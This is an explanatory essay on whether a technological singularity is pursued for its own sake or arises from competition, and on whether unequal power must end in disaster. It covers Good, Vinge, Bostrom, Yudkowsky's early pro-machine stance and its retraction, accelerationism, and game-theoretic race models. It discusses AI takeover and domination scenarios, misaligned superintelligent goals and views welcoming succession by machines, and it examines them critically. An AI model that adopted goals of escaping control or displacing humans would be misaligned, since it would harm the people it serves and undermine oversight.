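# Is a technological singularity a goal or a by-product of development, and must unequal power end in disaster?

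## What do "singularity", "goal in itself" and "unbalanced power" mean?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence causes change too fast or too strange to predict by ordinary forecasting. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching singularity in human history. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the central argument in the 1960s, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its familiar form in 1993. Most later discussion has been about artificial intelligence (AI).

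Writers have long disagreed about whether a singularity will happen and how soon. Whatever their view on that, they also disagree about whether anybody pursues a singularity for its own sake, or whether it would result from many people pursuing other things, such as profit or military strength. A third dispute is whether disaster must follow if the change leaves one government, company or machine far stronger than everybody else.

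### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

Most writers date Good's argument to 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His reasoning has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
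3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design still better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought one would probably be built before 2000, but none was.

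The four steps do not specify how long each redesign takes, or whether the next one is harder than the last. If the first redesign takes two years and every later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches four years, so an unlimited number of redesigns would fit inside four years. If instead every redesign takes two years and yields a machine 10% better, the machines improve by about 5% a year, which is substantial growth but hardly an explosion.

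Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good at length and drew the darker conclusion that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued by analogy that progress would be very rapid. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, about four years of that period remain.

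Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed. He took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a simple, smooth model fails. In a 1998 reply to critics, he said he had never meant that anything becomes infinite, so the endless series above is not his claim.

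### Three claims under one word

Those critics were the contributors to a symposium on the essay in the magazine *Extropy*, which the economist Robin Hanson put together. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to at least three different things:

- Verticality: technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: minds far more capable than human ones come into existence.
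- Unpredictability: past a certain point, people today cannot know what the world will be like, however hard they think about it.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but the results were fairly predictable, it was unclear whether there had been no singularity or Vinge had misdescribed the one that occurred. Bostrom granted that this was a question about words, but thought it worth settling before it caused misunderstandings.

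In his reply, Vinge treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of Superintelligence. He restated his own position, which was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that progress under it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. "Less understandable" is much weaker than "unknowable". Vinge still intuitively favoured "unknowable", but he admitted that the milder view had become more appealing to him.

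Bostrom had pressed him on this point, arguing that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, then nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, since no present action has a foreseeable effect on it. Bostrom also predicted, among other things, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that several competing superintelligences would behave partly as one would expect from economics. Later definitions can do without Unpredictability. The one in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which follows a scheme from 2012, has three parts: some quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will bring a discontinuity in human history.

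Only Superintelligence is directly relevant to the dispute about aims, because it is what people might build on purpose or by accident. Verticality matters indirectly, since people who want to stop a process need time to do so. If Strict Unpredictability held, no one could know anything about what would follow a singularity, so people could want one only for itself or as a gamble, not for what it would bring.

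The dispute about power assumes Superintelligence and a fair amount of Verticality. When progress is slow, rivals have time to copy whatever the leader has, and no great gap opens. The dispute also assumes that Unpredictability is false, or at least weak, because both the claim that overwhelming power must end in disaster and its denial are forecasts about the world after the change.

### Hard and soft takeoff

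"Takeoff" is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft one lasts years or decades.

Vinge's essay describes a hard takeoff, in which the posthuman era will already have begun "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a soft takeoff, in which AI speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years. This is soft only compared with Vinge's scenario. Governments would have years instead of days to react, but they would face a century's worth of new weapons and political upheavals in that time.

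Bostrom later cut the range differently. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. His "moderate" therefore straddles the line between hard and soft. He also proposed a simple equation:

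rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone estimates both terms. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise after AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and researchers, and later because the system would pass what he called the crossover, the point beyond which its own work drives most of its further improvement. He expected recalcitrance to fall or hold steady, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The summary found this argument unconvincing because many projects attract more effort without ever producing most of their own inputs, and the chapter gave no quantities to show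 why AI would differ.

Speed matters to both disputes, and the speed a person forecasts can differ from the speed they prefer. Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer.

### Wanting a singularity and being unable to avoid it

A goal in itself is something a person wants for its own sake, not for what it brings about. Good wanted the ultraintelligent machine as a means to human survival, so it was not a goal in itself for him. A by-product is an outcome of people's actions that none of them aims at.

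Whether anyone aims at the singularity is a separate question from whether anyone could prevent it, though writers often assume that an unintended outcome must be beyond control. No driver sets out to cause a traffic jam, yet a city can reduce jams by charging for the use of its roads. Conversely, a farmer may want rain but can't control whether it comes. Technological determinism, the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology, answers the question about prevention but leaves the question about aims open.

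| | Somebody aims at it | It needs nobody to aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| **People cannot avoid it** | Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998): it is good, and it is coming | Vinge (1993): competition will bring it about |
| **It could fail to happen** | Good (1965): human survival depends on building the machine early | Anders Sandberg (1998): growth sustains itself, but may change course or stop |

Vinge wrote that a singularity will happen if it can, because the advantages of automation are so great that any country that forbids it merely leaves it to others. He also listed reasons it might be technically impossible. One was that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 would be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. He denied that governments could choose to prevent a singularity that was technically possible. He still thought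 people could influence how it begins, as a small push in the right place can decide how an avalanche runs.

Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of building self-improving AI, wanted the singularity because he expected superintelligent minds to be better than people at working out what is good. He also thought a species could avoid the singularity only by dying out first.

The bottom row takes more interpretation. In the passage that made him famous, Good never discussed whether people could avoid the ultraintelligent machine. But his claim that survival depends on building it early makes little sense unless people might fail to build it in time. Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the future of technology, described technical growth in general as a process that may have begun with the curiosity of a few problem-solvers and now continues because many people earn their living from it. He thought nobody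 could say whether it would go on indefinitely. That makes a singularity contingent on circumstances and choices, but it does not mean that anyone could halt the process on purpose.

Vinge himself saw a danger in the top left cell. In his reply, he wrote that he felt strong sympathy with Yudkowsky's contribution, and then noticed that pairing "this is good" with "this is inevitable" has powered many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. He added that sometimes both are true. Each still needs its own evidence, since admiring something doesn't make it more likely.

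### Power: having it, using it, and doing harm with it

Power is unbalanced when one actor is much stronger than all the others. The imbalance can be larger or smaller, and it becomes a decisive strategic advantage once the strongest actor's lead is large enough to let it dominate the world if it chooses. Bostrom introduced that term in *Superintelligence*. A state might be many times richer and better armed than any rival and still fall short of this threshold if its rivals could do it unacceptable damage in return.

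*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the older term "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, a democratic world republic, or even a world without a government in which everyone shares the same basic values or enforces the same moral code. It may contain many kinds of people and groups with different goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral".

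A singleton therefore need not grow out of unbalanced power, since comparable states could agree to form one. Unbalanced power also doesn't always produce a singleton. In the same paper, Bostrom noted that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, which allows for an agency that doesn't. When he described the harmful case, he also distinguished obtaining the advantage from using it to harm the rest of humanity or to seize enormous resources.

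The claim that unequal power must end in disaster involves three stages: an actor gains a decisive advantage, uses it to impose its will, and thereby causes a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's freedom or prospects. An actor can stop at any stage. It might hold the advantage and leave others alone, or use it only to prevent wars. The chance of going from the first stage to the last is found by multiplying the chances of each step. If, for illustration, an actor with a decisive advantage had an 80% chance of using it, and such use had an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the advantage would lead to catastrophe by this route 64% of the time. That would be an appalling risk, but it would not make disaster inevitable.

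Even the first stage can be hard to recognise. In the online discussion of this part of Bostrom's book that Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States may have held a decisive advantage just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, and chose not to use it. Another doubted that the advantage was decisive, because the Soviet Union had recovered from far heavier losses in 1941 and 1942 than a few bombs could have inflicted. If the second reader was right, American power was unbalanced but not overwhelming, and the United States could not have dominated the world even if it had tried.

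Catastrophe can also come without a decisive advantage. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler of the world may have to be safe from every attack others could mount, now or later. An AI that wrecked civilisation and was itself destroyed in the same attack would have caused a catastrophe without dominating anything.

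## Who has wanted a singularity for its own sake, and on what grounds?

Yudkowsky opened his contribution to the 1998 symposium by warning that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He did not know whether superintelligent machines would improve human beings or take them apart for their atoms. He promised to balance both sides' interests where he could, but if it came down to "Us or Them", he would side with the machines. He had T-shirts that gave 2005 as the date of the singularity, which he called a target, not a prediction.

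Within two years he had turned this preference into a programme. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000, revised 2001) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works to bring it about. Expecting it was not enough. The singularity had to be "a major goal", strong enough that the person made plans specifically for it, and a singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died in an accident.

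A major goal can be only a means to something else, as when a student organises ten years around a medical degree in order to treat patients. Yudkowsky said that a singularitarian could value the singularity as a means to some greater end, or help out of curiosity, and most of his own reasons were about what it would bring. He noted that 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped for a future in which every human mind could keep growing without limit. He also argued from survival, saying that somebody would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience.

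Yudkowsky went further in one passage, imagining a "Shiva-Singularity" in which people somehow know for certain that any superintelligence will exterminate them. Even then, he wrote, creating one might be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. Since people would not benefit, the only reason left to want a singularity would be the worth of whatever replaces them. But he insisted that a singularitarian must be willing to share everyone else's fate, so a person who hoped to become the first superhuman mind and leave the rest behind did not qualify, despite wanting a singularity.

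The label soon became much broader. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the term, Yudkowsky narrowed it, and other writers have since applied it to anyone who predicts a singularity. In The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Counting self-described singularitarians would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many people want a singularity for its own sake.

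### The argument from moral ignorance

Yudkowsky's 1998 case had four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows what is ultimately good.
2. Minds far more intelligent than ours would be better at working it out.
3. Once they had worked it out, they would be more likely to act on it, and better able to.
4. So the right thing to aim at in the meantime is greater intelligence.

Strictly speaking, this makes the singularity a means. Yudkowsky called higher intelligence a "subgoal" and thought that if the singularity was not the meaning of life, it was at least an excellent stand-in. But the end it serves is unspecified and might not include human survival. Anyone who accepts the argument will therefore behave almost exactly like someone who wants a singularity for its own sake, since nothing people now value can count against it. Yudkowsky accepted this consequence, writing that if the machines exterminated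 you, they would have reasons so compelling that you would agree if you could understand them.

He also had an answer for people who doubted that there is any ultimate good. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of posts from 2008 about his early mistakes. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the case for building a superintelligence comes to

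p × (value of building − value of not building, if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × (0 − 0)

The second term is zero whatever p is, so one can always reason as if life has a meaning. On this reasoning, someone who objected that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was saying either that wiping out humanity would be right, or that nothing is right, in which case building the superintelligence could not be wrong.

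The argument depends on those zeros. Suppose people would still rather live than die in a universe without objective meaning. Let p be one half, and suppose, purely for illustration, that building is worth 10 if life has a meaning and −100 to people if it has none. The total is then 5 − 50 = −45, and building is a bad mistake. Putting zeros in the second term assumes that human preferences count for nothing in a universe without objective meaning.

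In 1998 Yudkowsky ranked "rational goals", even hypothetical ones, above the "arbitrary" goals that evolution had left in people. Ten years later, in *Could Anything Be Right?*, he argued against this view. He wrote that if you throw out everything evolution gave you, you throw out your whole brain, including the intuition that evolution is a poor source of morality.

The second and third steps assume that moral truths exist regardless of who is thinking about them, that a sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and that discovering them must make that mind obey them, whatever it wanted before. Many philosophers hold the first two claims, but the third is much harder to defend. A selfish man may understand that cheating is wrong and cheat anyway, and a machine could likewise know more about ethics than anyone alive and not care about acting ethically.

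Bostrom raised this objection in the same symposium. He thought it was a mistake to expect a being to "revolt" and adopt a worthy goal once it became intelligent enough, since that is at most a law of human psychology. A superintelligence might have no purpose except to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He added that it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build such a thing, and he thought unintended values would result from a serious mistake by the builders.

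Yudkowsky's theory made that kind of mistake more likely because he based engineering advice on it. He told programmers not to give an AI fixed goals. A goal like "serve humans" could go wrong if the machine came to count robots as humans. He expected an AI whose goals rested on logic alone to become inert when its reasoning went wrong.

### Why Yudkowsky gave it up

Yudkowsky learned of the idea of the singularity in 1996 and immediately decided to spend his life on it. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalled that when someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as one more attempt to belittle intelligence. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, so he was sure that far more intelligence would produce "supermorality". In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that his plan in those years was to bring about any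 superintelligence as fast as possible, by any method that looked as if it might work.

Yudkowsky's first doubt was about fairness to a donor, Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, through which Yudkowsky meant to build his AI. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to Yudkowsky in 2000 that Atkins would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. He took this for a minor flaw in a sound theory and tried to fix it by asking how a programmer could write a morality into a machine as a fallback.

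The patch grew into a research programme. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky separated the question of whether a new mind would benefit the world from the question of how to build one, and set out to design AI that would be benevolent. His strategy changed much less than his theory. He still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had the money, and as late as 2002 he thought the original plan might have worked.

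He finally abandoned it when he formed the general idea of an optimization process, which he defined in *My Naturalistic Awakening* as one "that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Until then he had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. While writing a science-fiction story, he saw that a device in it had something in common with both, though it was neither a mind nor a form of evolution. An optimization process can steer towards any outcome, so its skill at steering does not make the outcome good.

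When he reexamined his old design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. An AI told only to prepare for some unknown purpose keeps preparing. He thought his design would have converted everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers and stored energy, with nothing to use them for.

Another of his posts, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, contains a short proof that no argument can persuade every possible mind. For any physical system that accepts a given argument, one can build a second system just like it except for a hidden part that forces the opposite answer at the crucial moment. There is therefore no guarantee, as he had once assumed, that every intelligent mind will follow moral truth. The proof does not show that moral truth doesn't exist, since the second system may be wrong.

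A reader commenting on *My Naturalistic Awakening* objected that not every mind is an optimizer with a fixed set of preferences. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the old plan safe, because the plan was safe only if every possible superintelligence would turn out good. The proof leaves the values of real machines dependent on how people build them, so it doesn't show that those machines will be bad.

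These posts are a memoir, written six to twelve years after the events. Yudkowsky warned that he could not be sure of the order of events or even the years, and one reader who remembered the period put the change of mind about a year earlier. The error is easier to check, because the 1998 text survives and contains the faulty argument.

### Later advocates

A magazine asked Kurzweil whether the expansion of human intelligence was an end in itself. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) replied that people would eventually fill the matter and energy in their part of the universe with their intelligence, and "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself". The question was leading and his answer was hedged, but he went on to describe the awakening of the whole universe as a form of enlightenment, so for him progress is at least partly an end. He did not have to choose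 between "Us" and "Them", because he regards the intelligence that spreads through the universe as ours. Elsewhere he has written at least as much about curing disease and extending life, which makes progress a means as well.

In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a movement with far fewer reservations. He forecast that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people, and that the resulting war would kill billions. The "Cosmists" would favour building artilects, primarily for their own sake. Their belief would be close to a religion, with humanity as the "stepping stone" to a higher form of being. But de Garis did not think the outcome depended on the Cosmists' desire for a singularity. He also expected a robot industry too large to stop, and American and Chinese defence ministries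 that could not let each other get ahead.

De Garis's evidence that Cosmists exist came from his lectures, where he asked audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. The result was usually between 40/60 and 60/40. He didn't say how many people voted, and people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are unlikely to represent the public. Some may also have voted yes because they wanted the cures artilects might invent, rather than artilects for their own sake. De Garis described himself as highly ambivalent, although he was then directing a four-year project to build an artificial brain.

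Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a real movement that comes closer to the Cosmists than most. It began online in 2022 with a set of principles by two pseudonymous writers, one of whom, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They claimed that the laws of thermodynamics favour civilisations that capture and use ever more energy, and they urged people to go along with this "will of the universe". They declared no particular loyalty to biological life. On their view, the goal is the growth of intelligence and energy use, and people matter because they currently carry it forward. The argument is weak because it derives a duty from a tendency. Even if matter does tend towards greater complexity and energy use, that is no reason to help it along, just as the body's tendency to decay is no reason to neglect one's health. Many people who adopted the label seem to have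 meant little more by it than faster growth and lighter regulation.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed the movement's language, endorsed accelerationism by name and listed the two pseudonymous founders among his "patron saints". Despite his worshipful tone, he treated progress as a means of helping people. He wanted abundance and economic growth, claimed that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and insisted that technology and markets work for human beings. He also invests in the companies that would profit, which is a reason to check his claims about benefits carefully.

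Richard Sutton is harder to classify. A founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, he gave a talk called *AI Succession* in 2023. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable.

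All four steps of Sutton's argument are about what will happen, so they cannot show that anyone should be pleased. He addressed that separately, describing designed intelligence as the next stage in a sequence that runs from dust to stars, planets and life, and suggesting that people take pride in bringing it about. He granted that people could instead see the machines as strangers and be horrified, and he treated how to see them as a choice. This suggests that he values succession for its own sake, though his forecast does not rely on that value.

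People who welcome succession by machines often compare the machines to children. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* discusses Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be the "bootloader" for digital superintelligence, the small program that starts a computer's main system. The essay suggests that Musk may have accidentally answered the old question of the meaning of life. In its view, people have always identified with the next generation, however strange its future looked, and this time that generation might be made of silicon. But children are born with most of their parents' nature, while a machine need not share any of it. Those who hope for worthy successors have to explain why the successors would be worthy, and as Yudkowsky found, intelligence alone does not guarantee it.

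### What the AI companies say they want

Four leading companies gave public reasons in 2025 and early 2026 for building machines of this kind. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else. He justified the work by the faster science, higher productivity and better lives he expected from it. A month later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own aims. Google DeepMind, in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025), pointed to benefits such as better medical diagnosis and education. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can.

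Anthropic gave a different kind of reason in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it called its position a calculated bet. It argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for the leading developers to be ones who care about safety. It added that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

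Taken at face value, these statements all treat superintelligence as a means, not as something worth having apart from its effects. In Anthropic's case, the means makes sense only if others would build it regardless. A means is still intended, so this does not make superintelligence a by-product. A government that dams a river for electricity intends to build the dam, but does not intend to flood the villages downstream if it fails. Similarly, these companies may intend to build superintelligence without intending all the upheaval that would follow.

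Such documents are better evidence of what a company wants to be held to than of what its leaders privately want. Executives write them for customers, investors, recruits and regulators, who like to hear about medicine and prosperity, so a leader who wanted digital beings to succeed humans would have good reason to leave that out. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans. This is one guest's recollection of one conversation, but it describes a view that readers could not have inferred from Google's product announcements.

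Behaviour would be more revealing, especially where the same end could be reached by other means. If narrower AI systems could deliver the same cures at lower risk, someone who wants superintelligence only for the cures should be happy to switch, while someone who wants it for its own sake, or for the profits, would look for reasons to carry on. An outsider would still find it hard to tell devotion from ambition, because both lead a person to keep building.

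### How much does ideology explain?

In 1998, Vinge warned about the persuasive power of combining "this is good" with "this is inevitable", and he was suspicious of himself as well as of Yudkowsky. In the same set of replies, he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He thought that any thinker who denies having a bias is at least self-deceiving.

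Many later advocates have also called a singularity both desirable and inevitable. De Garis's Cosmists think artilects are glorious and that curiosity makes them unavoidable. Sutton calls succession inevitable and asks people to be proud of it. The combination is effective because it gives advocates a reply both to those who think the change would be bad and to those who think it could be stopped. But the two claims are in tension, because if a singularity is coming whatever anyone does, nobody needs to work for it. Advocates usually respond by arguing about timing. Yudkowsky, for example, held that somebody would build a superintelligence sooner or later, and that delay would leave people now living to die of old age.

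Vinge's own remedy was to watch events unfold and compare them with the scenarios people had imagined. That is a fair way to test the forecast, but it helps much less with the claim that the outcome is good, because by the time anyone could observe the outcome, it might be too late to object.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much broader charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), that the race to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping ideologies whose initials form the acronym. One is singularitarianism, and the others include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres traced these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the ideologies' promise of utopia lets companies pursue systems with no defined purpose while escaping responsibility for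 the harm they do now.

They have good evidence about how the field began. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when the subject was disreputable, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. By then Yudkowsky had long since stopped believing that a superintelligence would necessarily be good, so he passed on mostly the conviction that superintelligence was possible and enormously important.

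The charge is weaker as an account of why development continues. People who share the bundle's beliefs draw opposite conclusions from them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while the accelerationists want to go faster, so belief in the importance of superintelligence cannot by itself explain a decision to build it. Companies that sell advertising, software and computing power also want more capable AI for ordinary commercial reasons and because they fear their rivals. Those reasons would remain even if every believer in a singularity resigned, though the companies would lose some of their founders and many of their researchers.

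## How could competition produce a singularity that nobody aims at?

Vinge argued that banning automation merely leaves it to others, because each advance gives its users an advantage, which could be economic, military or "even artistic". For example, a firm that automates its design work can undercut one that doesn't. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

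A singularity could arise without anyone wanting superhuman intelligence, or even expecting it. Vinge's clearest examples involve what he called intelligence amplification, in which a person and a computer together think better than the person could alone. He noted that the developers of such tools mostly don't recognise their work as a step towards a singularity. They are building software for office teams, remote access to networks, or links between nerves and chips for people who have lost a limb, and each product has its own customers or patients. He expected that the final step might surprise even the researchers who took it, who would protest that they were only adjusting some parameters in a system whose earlier versions had never woken up.

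Competition would also influence what kind of machine people build. Vinge argued that any built-in rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less able than an unrestrained one, so competitors would favour the more dangerous version.

This argument has a gap, because the last advance may not help its owner even if every earlier one did. A machine its owner cannot control may be no advantage, and Vinge himself thought that confining such a machine was impractical. A country that knew which advance was the last would have a selfish reason to stop just before it, so the argument is strongest if nobody can tell beforehand which one that is. It also assumes that there is always a "someone else" outside the ban. That is plausible when one country acts alone, but a ban by every country would fail only if some of them cheated.

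### A growth loop that needs no rivals

In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, Anders Sandberg described a process that would continue even without rivalry between states. People want solutions to old problems, or new possibilities, and inventors develop products to meet that demand. The products create more problems and possibilities, which lead to more demand. People who earn their living from this loop, for example by marketing the goods or discovering what else customers might want, have a rational interest in keeping it going. Sandberg added that a few people make a living opposing technology.

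The gains from this loop are also rarely lost. Some techniques have disappeared, such as the Roman recipe for concrete, but Sandberg thought people generally pass on practical knowledge as long as it is useful. A Greek engineer of the Hellenistic period could do what Egyptian engineers had done centuries earlier, and a little more.

If Sandberg is right, a truce between rival powers would not be enough to stop development, because millions of their citizens would still depend on the next product for their wages. His loop can explain why somebody is always working on the next machine, but it doesn't explain why the sequence should end in superintelligence. He pointed out that human population growth had looked exponential until people had better prospects and began to have fewer children. He also imagined that chip-makers might be unable to keep shrinking their components in the 2020s. Their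 efforts might then weaken, or they might turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel, and by the time smaller components were ready the industry might have moved in another direction. The industry has in fact turned to parallel processors, and developers now train AI on them.

### When both sides would rather stop

A simple game can show how two countries, A and B, might both keep building more powerful AI even though each would prefer that both stop. Each country either holds back or continues. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.

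| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by holding back. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by holding back. So whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It makes Vinge's argument precise, because neither country values the machine for its own sake, and each would give it up if that guaranteed the other would too.

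The result depends on the two countries facing this choice only once. If they face it repeatedly, each can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to continue development forever if the other cheats. A country that cheats then gains 1 point in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). Cheating stops being worthwhile once the expected number of later rounds is at least one, which is the case when each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. But this may not work for a singularity. If one round of cheating gives a country a decisive strategic advantage, the other may never be able to retaliate.

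Verification works faster. Suppose B has a chance q of catching A cheating in time to resume its own work at once, which would cut A's score from 4 to 2. Cheating then earns A 4 − 2q on average, so A does better to hold back if q is more than one half. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They policed the system without any outside authority.

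Inspecting software is much harder than seeing that a boat is in the wrong place. Assadi also describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote code for an imaginary inspection under a nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look harmless to expert judges but contain a hidden trick. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

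Countries could instead change the scores directly. Assadi cites a proposal that governments joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they break the treaty. In the table above, a deposit worth more than 1 point would leave a country worse off for cheating.

Fear of a shared disaster also changes the game, though not reliably. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster if one or both countries continue, and that a disaster is worth −6 to each. A country that continues alone now gets 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, and the other scores change in the same way.

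| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −0.4, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If A expects B to hold back, A now does better to hold back too and get 3 instead of 2. But if A expects B to continue, A still does better to continue and get 0.4 instead of −0.4. Mutual restraint and mutual continuation are now both stable, and the countries end up with restraint, the better outcome, only if each trusts the other to hold back. This may be the best defence of Vinge's claim that frightened governments would carry on, since they might all fear the machine but fear being the only ones without it more.

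The danger might instead come from haste, so that one developer working alone would be safe but a race would end in disaster half the time. If both countries continued, each would then get a payoff of −2, so a country that was sure its rival would continue should stop and accept a payoff of 1. That would prevent the race, but the rival would still build the machine.

### Trading safety for speed

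Builders choose how carefully to work, as well as whether to continue or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team builds and chooses only how much safety to give up for speed.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

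When μ is large, skill decides the race and teams gain little by skimping on safety, but when μ is small, skimping can decide it. The last parameter is the teams' enmity, e. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε has something to gain and something to lose:

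- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

If the gain is larger, every team has a reason to cut its safety further. If the loss is larger, every team has a reason to restore some. They settle where the two are equal:

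s = μ/(ne), or 1 if μ/(ne) is greater than 1

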